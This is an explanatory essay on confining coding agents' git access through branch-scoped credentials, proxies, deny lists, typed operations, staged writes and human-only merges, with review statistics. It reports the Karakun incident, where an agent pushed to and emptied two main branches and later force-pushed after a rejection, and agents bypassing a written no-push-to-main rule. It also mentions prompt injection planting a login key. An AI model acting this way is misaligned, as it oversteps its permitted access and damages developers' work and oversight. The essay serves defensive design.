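GitHub's access tokens apparently can't be limited to specific branches. When GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens in 2022, owners could limit a token to certain repositories and kinds of action, but not to certain branches. In November 2026, Anthropic's documentation on cloud environments told users who wanted to restrict branches to set up rules on GitHub, which suggests that tokens still had no branch setting. A token that can write to `payments` can therefore also write to `main`, unless something else prevents it.

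A rule on the hosting server can limit an agent to one branch. GitHub's branch protection applies a rule to everyone who pushes to a branch, except accounts with permission to bypass it. To confine an agent to `fix-refund`, an administrator would have to protect every other branch, let the human developers bypass the protection, and give the agent an account that cannot. The unprotected branch would change with every task. Leaving all branches with a given prefix open to agents takes less work, so server rules suit prefix limits better than single-branch limits.

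The separate account is essential because Anthropic's cloud agents normally use the GitHub access that the user has connected. Anthropic points out that if this access can bypass a rule, the rule does not block the agent's push.

Pushes can also be limited by using a host whose credentials record branches, such as Code Storage, or by placing a proxy between the agent and the server. The proxy is a program that forwards only the requests that its rules allow.

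### One push through a checking proxy

When Anthropic launched Claude Code on the web in October 2025, it described a proxy that handled all of a session's git traffic and checked the branch. In the payments example, a push would go like this:

1. The service starts an isolated session with a copy of `payments` and gives git a scoped credential, which works only at the proxy. The session's configuration names `payments` and `fix-refund`.
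2. The agent commits its correction as D and pushes. Git sends the proxy the new commit, the request to move `fix-refund` from C to D, and the scoped credential.
3. The proxy verifies the credential and compares the repository and branch in the push with the configuration. If the push names `main`, the proxy refuses it and nothing reaches GitHub.
4. The proxy attaches the developer's real GitHub token and forwards the push.
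5. GitHub checks the token and applies its own branch protection. If `fix-refund` has a rule against force-pushes, a push that passed the proxy can still fail here.

The real token never enters the session, so no program there can leak it, even if an attacker controls the code the agent runs. A stolen scoped credential would be of little use, since it works only through the proxy, which accepts pushes to only one branch. The two checks also back each other up. If someone configures the wrong branch at the proxy, GitHub's protection still covers `main`, provided the developer's own account cannot bypass it.

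For step 3, the proxy has to read the contents of the push, because when git works over the web, the address of the request includes the repository but not the branch. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a tutorial for its agent-sandboxing software OpenShell, uses a network policy that permits requests by host, method and path. Pushes to `main` and `fix-refund` go to the same path, so a rule of this type cannot allow one and block the other.

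The tutorial also shows why a check on git alone is not enough. The developer asks Claude Code to write a small script and push it to a repository, and the sandbox blocks the attempt. In the log that NVIDIA prints, the blocked request is an attempt to create the file through GitHub's API, which can write files to a branch without git. The agent probably chose the API only because it looked easiest. But by Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, a limit on `main` has to cover both git and the API, and a proxy that reads only git traffic would miss writes made through the API.

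### Four products, and what each one limits

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent comes closest to the definition. According to GitHub, the agent can push to only one branch, normally a new one whose name starts with `copilot/`. The repository's branch protection and required checks also apply to the agent. Its commits name Copilot as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author, so a team can tell which changes came from the agent.

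The exception is work on an existing pull request. If a reviewer mentions `@copilot` on a colleague's pull request from `invoice-tax` to ask for a missing test, Copilot gets write access to `invoice-tax`. The agent can still push to only one branch, but that branch holds somebody else's work. Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent this way, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else, so nobody gains access to a branch they could not already change. The branch is also determined by where the person asked, so an outsider cannot switch the agent to a different one by planting text in a file.

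Claude Code's cloud sessions no longer limit pushes to a single branch. In late July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* stated that a session could push only to its current working branch. The November version stated that the proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update" and referred users to GitHub's branch protection. According to that version, the proxy still swapped the scoped credential for the real token, and it rejected branch deletions and tag pushes.

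The rules for scheduled runs loosened as well. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* described agents that start on a timer or in response to an event. They could push only to branches that began with `claude/`, unless the owner switched on "Allow unrestricted branch pushes". That setting was still in Anthropic's documentation in July, but by November it was gone and routines had become "scheduled tasks". The agent still pushes to a `claude/` branch by default, but Anthropic says the prompt can direct it to another branch.

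The prefix is therefore now an instruction rather than an enforced limit. Most scheduled tasks start in auto mode, so a classifier may still stop a push that looks wrong, though classifiers make mistakes. A team that had left `main` unprotected in July because the proxy blocked the agent from pushing to it would have lost that protection without changing anything. There may be a good reason for the change, since a strict limit prevents the agent from updating an existing branch when a user wants it to. Copilot handles that case by granting access to the one extra branch, which seems the better solution.

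Code Storage puts the limit into the credential itself. Its credentials are JSON Web Tokens, signed strings that state their own permissions, and each can carry an ordered list of rules about refs. Under Code Storage's *Ref Policies*, a developer could confine the refund agent with two rules:

```json
[
  ["refs/heads/fix-refund", ["no-force-push"]],
  ["*", ["no-push"]]
]
```

For each ref in a push, the server looks for the first rule whose pattern matches and applies only that one. A push to `fix-refund` matches the first rule and goes through if it moves the branch forward. A push to `main` or to a tag matches only the `*`, and the server rejects it. The rules apply to this credential alone, so the developer can hold another for the same repository with no such limits. They also cover both routes, git pushes and the API methods that change refs. (The `no-force-push` rule permits deletion,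 so this policy is not quite the strict version that preserves every commit.)

If the developer puts the `*` rule first, the agent cannot push anything, and she finds out by morning at the latest. If she leaves it out, everything appears to work, but the agent can push anywhere because Code Storage permits writes that no rule matches. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would deny such writes. A final `*` also covers a temporary branch called `main`, which a rule for `main` does not match because the service stores temporary branches under longer names.

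OpenShell limits which repository an agent can push to and leaves branch restrictions to GitHub. Its default policy lets the agent read from GitHub but not write. In the March 2026 version of the tutorial, the developer tells a second coding agent why the push was blocked. That agent drafts a new policy, which she reviews before applying. The new policy allows pushes to a single repository and every type of API request for it. A version from May still describes NVIDIA's policy as access to a specific repository. The tutorial also puts the developer's GitHub token inside the sandbox, where the agent can read it. The policy limits what the token can do from within the sandbox, but if the token leaked, only GitHub's own rules would limit its use elsewhere.

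### The Karakun incident

In August 2026 Karakun, a software company, published an engineer's account of an agent that emptied the `main` branches of two repositories. The engineer was using Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 model for routine maintenance and had asked for a script to tidy a build configuration file. The script had a bug that made the file invalid. The agent rightly wrote a unit test for the script, but the script ran as soon as it was imported, so the test cloned both repositories, wrote the invalid configuration into them, committed it and pushed it to `main`.

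When the builds started to fail, the agent tried to undo its commits. It worked from a shallow clone, a copy that holds the latest commit but none of the earlier ones. Git therefore treated the latest commit as the one that had created every file, and undoing it deleted them all. The agent committed the result without looking at it and pushed again, which removed 151 files from one `main` branch and 723 from the other.

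One of those pushes started a deployment to the live site. The empty project failed to build, so the hosting provider kept serving the previous version, which the engineer calls pure luck. The agent later made full clones and restored both repositories.

The session ran in auto mode, and the classifier allowed every step, although the engineer had come to think of the model and the classifier as two layers of safety. Each command was ordinary in itself, but the state of the repositories made the commands dangerous. A classifier that evaluates a command to run a test does not detect that the test will push to `main`.

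If the agent's only credential had been valid for a single branch in each repository, the server would have refused the test's pushes. The agent never typed a push command, but the server checks every push, whatever triggered it. The test would have ended with an error, both `main` branches would have kept their valid configuration, and the agent would not have attempted the repair it did so badly. If it had made the same faulty commit on its own branch, the resulting pull request would have deleted 723 files, which reviewers would probably have noticed.

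Limiting pushes to a single branch works only if the agent's machine has no broader credential for the same repositories. A script uses whatever login git finds, which on an engineer's own machine is usually the engineer's. The limit is much easier to apply in a fresh cloud session, which starts with no logins.

Ordinary branch protection would have stopped the same pushes, and the engineer now recommends it as the first safeguard. The engineer had left the `main` branches unprotected on purpose, to be able to push small changes straight to them in what were personal projects. Protection would have blocked those pushes too, and exempting the engineer's account would also have exempted the agent, which used the same account. A single-branch credential avoids this problem because it restricts only the agent.

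For these projects, the engineer instead used a hook on the local machine that runs before every push. Claude Code and Codex set a marker in the environment of each command they run, and any script the command starts inherits it. If the hook finds the marker, it refuses a push to `main`. The engineer tested this with a staged emergency in which a bad commit had taken down production. With only a written rule that changes to `main` must go through a pull request, the agent pushed straight to `main` in 2 of 7 runs. With the hook installed, it did so in none of 18, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 15%. The engineer says the hook is "not a wall", because it works only if the agent doesn't use certain overrides, and it protects only one machine.

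The two pushes to `main` in the test are a hard case for enforced limits, because both were correct and carefully checked repairs. A single-branch limit would have blocked them, and production would have stayed down until a person woke up and merged the fix. For most teams the limit is still worth the longer outage, since an agent that makes exceptions for emergencies has to recognise a real one, and the agent in the original incident also believed it was repairing `main` when it emptied it.

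A second mishap, two weeks later, is relevant to the stricter version of the limit. The agent tried to overwrite a branch with a cautious form of force-push, which fails if the remote branch has changed since the clone last updated its record of it. Git rejected the push, and the agent immediately repeated it with a plain force-push. This did no harm, because it replaced only the agent's own earlier commit. The engineer then found that the cautious form gives less protection than many people think. A background fetch updates the clone's record, and in a test the cautious push then succeeded and discarded two commits that the local branch had never included. A rule on the server does not have this weakness, because it compares the new commit with the current state of the remote branch.

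### What the agent can still write and read

Permission to move a branch is permission to change every file on it. On `fix-refund`, the agent can edit the refund code, but also the invoicing code, the tests, the build configuration and the `AGENTS.md` file that later agents will load. In the example from Bouras and colleagues, where planted text asks for an attacker's key in the login code, a single-branch limit would not prevent the edit. It would keep the edit off `main` until somebody merged it. Limits on files, such as those of their CapScope harness, address this separately, and a team can use both kinds. (The agent can also propose its changes as data for a trusted job to check and apply.)

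A push to the agent's own branch may also start a CI workflow, which can have effects outside that branch. The limit covers only the shared repository, so an agent on the developer's machine can still alter or delete her local branches, including commits she has not pushed yet.

Limiting pushes to a single branch does not restrict reading. An agent that may write only to `fix-refund` can normally fetch every branch of `payments` and its history, including a password that someone committed and later deleted. Code Storage's ref policies apply only to writes. Anthropic says the proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions serves API requests only for repositories attached to the session. This limits what the agent can read through those requests by repository, not by branch. GitHub treats leaks by Copilot as a separate risk and restricts the agent's internet access.

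In a public repository, an agent limited to one branch can still leak private data it saw earlier in the run, because anyone can read what it pushes to that branch.

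## Forbidding or mediating git commands

Under a single-branch limit, the agent still writes its own push command. The second restriction, mediated git, forbids the agent from running git commands directly against the shared repository. Every change to a shared ref goes through trusted software, which either checks the operation or performs it for the agent, and no process the agent starts holds a credential that would work without that software. The proxy that checks branch names is a simple form of mediated git.

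The restriction limits access to the server, not use of the git program. An agent can commit, merge and undo changes in its own clone without breaking the restriction, but the restriction is broken if the agent can change files on the server through the hosting site's API, even if it has no git program.

### What git commands can change

Committing in git saves work, but other git commands delete files, rewrite history, alter how git itself behaves, or change the copy that everyone shares.

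| What the command affects | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it only reads) | `log`, `diff`, `blame` | The agent sees old secrets in the history |
| Local files | `restore`, `clean`, `switch` | Uncommitted edits disappear |
| Local history | `commit`, `merge`, `rebase`, `reset` | Commits drop out of a branch |
| Git's own settings | `config`, `remote`, edits to hooks | Later commands start other programs or contact another server |
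| The shared repository | `push` | Colleagues' branches move or vanish |

Many commands belong in several rows. A merge changes both files and history. `git branch` can list, create or delete branches, depending on its options, so a rule that permits `git branch` permits all three.

Mistakes with local files and local history stay on one machine, but they can still destroy work. If the agent restores the last committed version of a file, git has no copy of the developer's uncommitted edits. Lost commits are easier to recover, because git normally keeps them for some weeks after the last branch stops pointing to them.

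Of the rows in the table, the settings need the most protection. Some of them name a program that git starts during ordinary commands, such as the editor for commit messages or the tool that compares two files. Hooks also run during ordinary commands. Anyone who can change these settings can therefore cause a program to run later with the developer's privileges, perhaps when she types a harmless git command the next morning. The settings also record which server the name `origin` refers to. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, concludes that a model free to choose git's arguments can select code or destinations indirectly, even if a filter blocks the obvious option. Reviewers can't see changes to the settings file or active hooks in a pull request, because git doesn't include either in commits.

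### What "simple push operations" means

GitHub states that Copilot cloud agent "can only perform simple push operations" and that it cannot directly run `git push` or other git commands. These statements are consistent if the agent requests a push to its branch and GitHub's software, which holds the credential, carries it out. The agent would then have no push command to which it could add a force option or the name of another branch.

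GitHub doesn't define "simple". It probably means adding commits to the one permitted branch without force-pushing or deleting anything, but a team that depends on this should set a branch protection rule. GitHub also doesn't say what the agent's request looks like or whether "other Git commands" includes local ones such as `git diff`. The statement appears under a heading about the agent's credentials, so it probably concerns commands that contact the server. Copilot's commits are signed, so anyone can verify that the agent made them and that nobody has altered them since, but GitHub doesn't say which component signs them.

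Four other designs are better documented.

### Deny lists that match command text

If an agent has a shell, the easiest way to restrict git is to compare each command with a list of forbidden patterns before it runs. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, describes Rel(AI)Build, a system that does this for existing products such as Claude Code and Cursor. Its patterns come from documented attacks on the software supply chain. The git patterns mostly protect git's settings by blocking commands that change settings for a whole account or machine, commands that redirect hooks, and direct edits to a repository's settings file.

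The list applies to every agent, including the coordinator. After a coding agent finishes a job, a second scan checks the lines the agent added, and the workflow can't move to its next phase until that scan is clean. None of the git patterns Madatha lists covers pushing, so the shared repository needs some other protection.

A deny list is ordinary code, so a persuasive prompt doesn't change which commands it blocks. But it checks only the text of a command. Karakun's agent entered a command to run a test, and the test itself pushed. The list also has to cover every dangerous form of each command, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder advise refusing whatever no rule permits. Madatha acknowledges that the patterns need upkeep and cover only techniques already documented.

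Madatha tested the list with 20 commands and file paths written to match its patterns, and it caught all 20. He stresses that such tests carry "no information about field effectiveness", since they only confirm that the patterns work as written. The experiment by Bouras and colleagues, in which a fixed list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, is more informative. Most of their attacks were requests for ordinary file changes, though, so a list that protects git's settings would do better against attacks on those settings.

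Some of Rel(AI)Build's strictest rules are not on the deny list. The prompt for the agent that handles git contains what Madatha calls hard constraints, such as never using `git config` and never writing to the hooks folder. Where the deny list has no matching pattern, these constraints depend on the model obeying them.

### Role tiers fixed at installation

Rel(AI)Build also gives each agent one of five tiers. A `readonly` agent can read and search files. A `scribe` can also write in folders that its definition names. Only the other three tiers include a shell: `operations` for git and deployment, `specialist` for coding, and `orchestrator` for coordination. Each definition lists the agent's tools, and the installer checks them against the agent's tier. If a documentation agent with the `scribe` tier lists a shell, installation fails and the agent never runs.

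This works well for agents that don't need a shell. A reviewing agent that can only read files can't push anything, even if a poisoned comment contains instructions to do so. But the tiers only control whether an agent gets a shell, not which git operations it can perform. The refund agent has to run tests, so it would be a `specialist`. Its shell would let it run any git command that the deny list doesn't match and use any git credentials on the machine.

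The installer also relies on the coding product to enforce the agent's declared set of tools after installation. According to Madatha, Claude Code rejects tools outside that set, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce it. In tests, Madatha added forbidden tools to 15 agent definitions, and the installer rejected all 15. He has not yet studied whether teams that use the system have fewer accidents.

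The case for checking at installation is that few people declare permissions. Madatha searched 10,008 public repositories and found explicit permissions in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, compared with a third of the files that define GitHub's automated workflows. He calls the first figure indicative because his parser was fragile and agent files have no standard syntax for permissions. Still, the true figure would have to be more than sixty times higher to match the workflow files.

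### Typed git operations

Zhang's Agent libOS, a software layer between an agent and the machine, offers git as a set of typed operations, which are functions with a fixed set of arguments. The model cannot write git commands itself. To create a branch, for example, it supplies a name and the software composes the command. The model can inspect the repository, change files and history, manage branches and tags, produce patches, and use existing remotes. No operation changes git's settings, clones a repository, or accepts a web address or credential from the model.

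The software also handles details that a text filter easily misses. For example, git could read a file name that begins with a dash as an option, so the software marks where the options end. It turns off hooks, editors and pagers, and refuses to run if the repository's settings specify certain other external programs.

Permissions are separate for the repository, each remote and each pull request (simulated in the local repository, not on GitHub). The refund agent could have permission to commit in `payments` but not to push to `origin`. Operations that Zhang classes as destructive need two further permissions and a person's approval, which covers only that exact operation and can be used once. In an unattended run, these operations would have to wait until morning. Permission to run `git` in a shell does not include any of these permissions.

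Before any change, the agent must present a token from an earlier look at the repository. The token is tied to the state of the branches, settings and files at that moment. If another agent has committed something since, the software refuses the change until the agent looks again. This prevents mistakes based on stale information, but it would not have stopped Karakun's agent from emptying two repositories, because that agent misread a clone that nobody else had changed.

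Agent libOS also labels data by sensitivity and tracks the labels as the agent works, so it can refuse to push secret data to a remote that isn't cleared to receive it. These labels come closer than Claude Code's own controls to enforcing a rule such as "never commit secrets", but they help only if the secret has the right label to begin with.

Zhang calls the design command mediation, not a sandbox. If the agent is allowed to run Python or another program, that program can start git with the full privileges of the user's account. Coding agents nearly always have this permission because they have to run tests. Typed git therefore protects the shared repository only if those programs can't reach credentials for the repository.

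Zhang tested the whole system on 33 scripted tasks in which no model made decisions. The tasks covered 14 areas, including files, shell commands and git. With the full system, none of the 119 effects was unauthorised, and the system refused nothing it should have allowed. With a plain wrapper around the same tools, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised. Zhang built the wrapper without the protections, so the comparison shows what they do in these tasks, not how often a real agent would misbehave. Zhang does not report a separate result for git. Zhang also ran 12 longer tasks with a real model, and all of them passed the safety checks. Three involved maintaining a repository, but they used git to inspect its status and differences, so they provide little evidence about pushing.

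### One patch through a staged write

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate product from Copilot cloud agent, does not let the agent's job push at all. It runs agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in an Actions run shares the same secrets and privileges by default. GitHub therefore splits the work into jobs with different permissions and passes only data between them. In this staged write, the agent proposes a change as data, and a separate trusted job checks and applies it.

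Suppose the company uses such a workflow to repair failing tests in `payments` overnight, with a limit of one pull request per run. The agent starts in a job whose GitHub token can only read. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, states the rule as

permissions(agent job) ∩ {contents: write, pull-requests: write, issues: write, …} = ∅

The `contents: write` permission allows changes to code and branches. The agent's job has none of the permissions in the braces, so its token can't push, even if a test script tries to. Local git still works. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the system automatically enables `checkout`, `branch`, `switch`, `add`, `rm`, `commit` and `merge`. The agent fixes the rounding, runs the tests and commits the result as D.

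The agent then calls a tool named `create_pull_request` with a title and a description. An intermediary, the gateway, checks that the request has the right fields and appends it to a file. Nothing has happened on GitHub yet. The system also exports the agent's commits and their messages as a patch, a text file that records which lines changed. When the agent's job ends, the request and the patch go into GitHub's storage for workflow files. The draft forbids passing requests through network connections or shared folders instead, because GitHub's storage has access control and keeps a log.

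A second job checks the proposal. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes it as another AI agent, with a prompt about security and no write permissions. It receives the request, the patch and the original task, looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations, and returns "pass" or "fail". If it returns "fail", the workflow ends before anything is written. Teams can add conventional scanners at this stage.

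The third job has permission to write and contains no agent. It checks the request in a fixed order: its format, the number of requests, unsafe text, links to unapproved sites, the target repository, and references to other items. If any check fails, the job makes no call to GitHub for that request. By default, a patch is also limited to 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes. The job rejects patches that change protected files, including lists of dependencies, agent instructions such as `AGENTS.md`, the README, and any top-level folder whose name starts with a dot (where teams usually keep configuration).

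The refund fix changes one source file and passes. The job fetches the latest `main`, applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens a draft pull request. If `main` has moved from C to E, git tries to apply the change to E. If the two conflict, the job applies the patch to C, the commit the agent started from, and the pull request shows the conflict for a person to resolve.

GitHub gives three reasons for the separation, which requires an extra job: it provides an audit trail, limits the damage from a misbehaving agent and defends against prompt injection. The argument is convincing for accidents like Karakun's. The test's pushes would have failed for lack of write permission. If the agent had then proposed its botched repair, the limit of 100 files would have stopped the patches for both repositories.

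It is weaker against a small, plausible change, such as the attacker's login key in the example from Bouras and colleagues. That change touches one ordinary source file, so nothing in it should trigger the fixed checks. Only the detection agent or a human reviewer could catch it. The detection agent is another fallible judge, and it reads material the attacker may have influenced. By default, it also uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks.

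Git's settings are also a risk, because the agent can write to the folder that trusted software later examines. The draft specification lists planted settings as a threat. To reduce it, the software prefers a repository list made before the agent started, searches only inside the workspace, and reads a single setting with a command that doesn't start hooks or other programs. Some risk remains, according to the draft. For example, altered settings could still make the software take a change from the wrong folder, so GitHub advises owners to name the permitted repositories explicitly.

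The draft is also unclear about which component holds the credential. According to its overview, the gateway has no access to GitHub's API, and write credentials are reserved for the later job. But the passage on planted settings describes the gateway's server as holding a GitHub token and later pushing. The specification should resolve this contradiction, because the protection depends on keeping write credentials away from the agent.

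GitHub's specification, documentation and engineering post give no measurements of the design, such as how many attacks it stopped, how often the detection agent misses one, or how many useful patches the checks refuse. The number of useful patches refused could matter in practice, because an agent that updates dependencies or documentation will often need to change protected files, and its owner will have to make exceptions.

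### Separate clones and the developer's own copy

None of this protects the developer's own files if the agent works in the same folder. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* describes several ways to give an agent a copy of the code inside a sandbox.

In direct mode, the sandbox shares the developer's folder. She sees each edit as it happens, but if the agent switches branches, the files in her folder change too. She and the agent also share the repository's git settings, so if the agent changes those settings, it could affect the commands she runs outside the sandbox.

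In clone mode, the agent works in its own clone and can only read the developer's repository. When the agent has finished, the developer fetches its branch, compares it with `main` and decides whether to keep it. Fetching copies commits but not the clone's settings or hooks. The agent can delete files or wreck the history in its clone without changing the developer's uncommitted work.

However, clone mode doesn't protect the shared repository. The clone inherits remotes such as `origin`, and Docker's instructions suggest asking the agent to push its branch there. The agent can do so only if the sandbox has access to credentials that allow it. By default, Docker lets the sandbox use the developer's SSH keys to sign commits, without copying the keys into it. If she uses the same key to push to the company's server, the agent may be able to push with it. For an unattended run, she should remove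 that access or give the sandbox a credential limited to one branch.

Docker describes an even stricter arrangement, which it presents as a convenience. The developer creates a worktree, a second folder attached to her repository, and shares only that folder with the sandbox. The repository's data is outside the folder, so the agent can edit files but can't use git to commit, create a branch or even check which files have changed. The developer does all of that herself, outside the sandbox. This is the easiest of these arrangements to understand, and it may be enough for a small fix.

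### What the agent loses

An agent without git can't search the history, which is often the quickest way to understand a bug. Suppose a test passed 1,000 commits ago and fails now. `git bisect` picks the middle commit, the agent runs the test there, and git discards the half that can't contain the change responsible. Repeating this about ten times finds the change. The search temporarily changes local files but doesn't need to write to the server. It needs the history back to the passing commit, so it may not work in a shallow clone.

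A rebase is harder to classify because only some rebases lead to a force-push. It replays commits on top of a newer starting point, so if `main` has moved to E, the agent can replace D with a new commit that makes the same correction but has E as its parent. The rebase itself is local, and if it happens before the first push, the agent can publish the result with an ordinary push. But if the server's `fix-refund` already points to D, publishing the new commit takes a force-push, because D isn't its ancestor. If force-pushes are forbidden, the agent can merge E into its branch instead, which leaves a less tidy history but can produce the same code.

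A staged write makes some rebases unnecessary, because the trusted job applies the patch to the latest `main`. The agent can resolve conflicts that exist while it is working, but the trusted job finds later ones after the agent has stopped, and someone then has to resolve them or start another run. GitHub's default method for updating an existing pull request produces signed commits but can't represent a merge commit, so an agent that resolved a conflict by merging may be unable to publish the merge this way. The owner can switch to an ordinary git push, which the trusted job still performs.

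| Task | What the agent needs locally | What it needs from the shared repository |
|---|---|---|
| Search the history | A clone with the full history | Read access, to make the clone |
| Commit, or undo a commit | A clone it can write to | Nothing more |
| Rebase before the first push | The same clone and the latest `main` | Read access |
| Resolve a conflict by merging | Both branches | Read access, then an ordinary push to its own branch |
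| Rebase after the first push | The same clone and the latest `main` | Permission to overwrite its own branch |
| Delete a shared branch or move a release tag | Almost nothing | Write access to that branch or tag |

The first four rows cover most of a programmer's work with git. Only the merge has to write to the server, and trusted software can do that. Banning git would therefore greatly hinder a coding agent, and it would add little protection if the agent's environment already held no write credential.

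Unlike the other rows, the last row covers operations that some agents legitimately need. A maintenance agent, for example, might be assigned to delete branches that nobody has touched for a year. Staged patches can't express branch deletion, and a general credential would allow far more than the job requires. A typed operation that deletes one named branch after a person approves it fits better. The approval can wait until morning because stale branches do no harm overnight.

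## Leaving the merge to a person

By morning the agent has corrected the rounding and put commit D on `fix-refund`. Customers still get 3.34, because `main` still points to C. Under the third restriction, only a person may merge the agent's work into `main`, and that person is free to refuse.

The hosting server can enforce this by denying the agent's account permission to merge into `main`. As with pushes, the limit has to cover its API too, because an API request can merge a pull request.

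A person must decide whether to merge, but software may carry out the merge. If a developer accepts D and the server merges it an hour later, when the tests have finished, that still counts as a merge by a person.

### Four rights over a pull request

A pull request goes through four steps on its way to `main`, and a team can let an agent take only some of them. Opening the pull request shows people the change without altering any branch. On GitHub it can start as a draft, which nobody can merge until someone marks it ready for review. Approving it records that a reviewer accepts the change, which matters mainly where branch protection requires approvals. Merging it adds the change to `main`.

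GitHub lets Copilot cloud agent take only the opening step.

| Right | Copilot cloud agent | The developer who asked for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Open a pull request | Yes, as a draft | Yes |
| Mark it ready for review | No | Yes |
| Approve it | No | Not where the repository requires approvals |
| Merge it | No | Yes, once it meets the repository's requirements |

An agent that could approve but not merge could supply the required approval for another agent's pull request, and a person might then merge it, believing that a colleague had checked the code. An agent that could merge but not approve could merge its own work in any repository that requires no approvals. Withholding permission to mark a pull request ready matters less, but it means that a person has to look at the draft before it joins the review queue.

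*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which compares agents' and people's pull requests reviewed by the same maintainers, shows how much merging depends on who holds the merge right. When someone other than the author had approved a pull request, it merged almost equally often for agents (95%) and people (96%). Without such an approval, 12% of the agents' pull requests merged, compared with 61% of the people's, and the author did the merge in 88% of those human cases. In the repository of the software company Airbyte, 152 of 162 human pull requests merged, although a third party had approved only 17. The agents' pull requests there had no author who could merge them, and 8 of the 97 without approval merged.

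The extra step can delay even small changes. In the crewAI project, an agent's pull request that deleted two lines stalled without an approval. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, another contributor approved the change after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

Few agents seem to merge on their own authority in public projects. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found an automated account authorising the merge in 54 cases, or 0.24% of the merged pull requests it examined. In 33 of those, a person had reviewed the change first and a bot only carried out the merge. The other 21 may have followed a rule that a person set up earlier, since GitHub's event log doesn't record why a bot merged a pull request.

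### Why the requester's approval does not count

If `payments` requires one approval, it must come from someone other than the developer who asked Copilot for the refund fix. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, her approval doesn't count toward the required number.

GitHub prevents people from approving pull requests they opened themselves. That rule alone would not stop a developer from asking Copilot for a change, approving it, and merging code that nobody else had seen, because Copilot is the author of the commits. GitHub therefore treats the person who asked for the change as if they were its author. For scheduled runs, it applies the same rule to whoever set up the automation.

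The idea, which accountants call separation of duties, is much older than coding agents. A clerk who can order goods, confirm that they arrived and pay the invoice can pay a supplier who doesn't exist. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought the principle into computer security in a 1987 paper that compared military and commercial practice. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* summarises their argument that most businesses care more that their records are correct than that they are secret, and that one important protection is to prevent any single person from carrying out a whole sequence of functions. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting held in response to the paper that October.

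According to the *Handbook of Information Security Management*, the two main elements of Clark and Wilson's model are separation of duties and the "well-formed transaction", which stops users from manipulating data directly. A coding agent's staged write resembles a well-formed transaction, since the agent can change the repository only through a procedure that checks the change. The human merge provides the separation of duties.

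GitHub's version depends on the history of each change. The developer can't approve the refund fix she asked for, but she can approve a fix her colleague asked for. Security researchers call this dynamic separation of duty. Nash and Poland, replying to Clark and Wilson, describe a dynamic policy from commercial practice. It could work efficiently, but the standard government criteria for secure systems could not express it.

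In a repository with one developer and no required approvals, the rule has no effect. She can ask Copilot for the fix, read it, mark it ready and merge it. The agent can't change `main` by itself because she does the merge, but no second person can notice if her request was a bad idea. If she switches on required approvals, nobody can give them, and she can merge only by exempting herself from that requirement.

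Many larger projects work much the same way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests in a public collection were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The equivalent figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code appears to get more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as an author checking her own work. For separation of duties she is closer to an author, even though she did not write the code, because she will probably bring any misunderstanding behind her request to the review.

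### Do reviewers read the change?

The argument for having a person do the merge has four premises: the reviewer reads the change, the reviewer is able to judge it, the server merges the same code that the reviewer saw, and a bad merge does more harm than a bad branch.

Studies of public repositories differ widely on how often anyone reviews an agent's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a large public collection gathered in 2025. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) used a later version of AIDev and a second collection, MOSAIC-3M. Agarwal and colleagues followed merged pull requests over time.

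| Study | What it counted | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all repositories | No recorded review of any kind | 61.4% | no comparison |
| Duma and colleagues, repositories with both kinds of author | No recorded review of any kind | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, AIDev | Merged with no outside comment or review | 79.3% | no comparison |
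| *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, MOSAIC-3M | Merged with no outside comment or review | 49.0% | no comparison |
| Agarwal and colleagues, mid-2025 | Merged with no human review | over 50% | about 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, early 2026 | Merged with no human review | approaching 14% | about 14% |

Much of the disagreement comes from which repositories the researchers include. Many agent pull requests are in projects with almost no code review. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, the agents' were slightly more likely to get a review. Other AI programs did most of that reviewing. From their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

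About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* reports that, among the pull requests it calls unprivileged, outsiders reviewed 63.6% of the agents' and 82.7% of the people's. The gap remained after adjusting for the size of the change and the popularity of the project.

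These figures show that people often merge changes without leaving any trace of a check, but they don't measure whether anyone read the code. A maintainer may study a change carefully and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues count a comment like "looks good" as human review, though a maintainer can write one without opening a file.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's internal records to follow 802 developers through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as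 high, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

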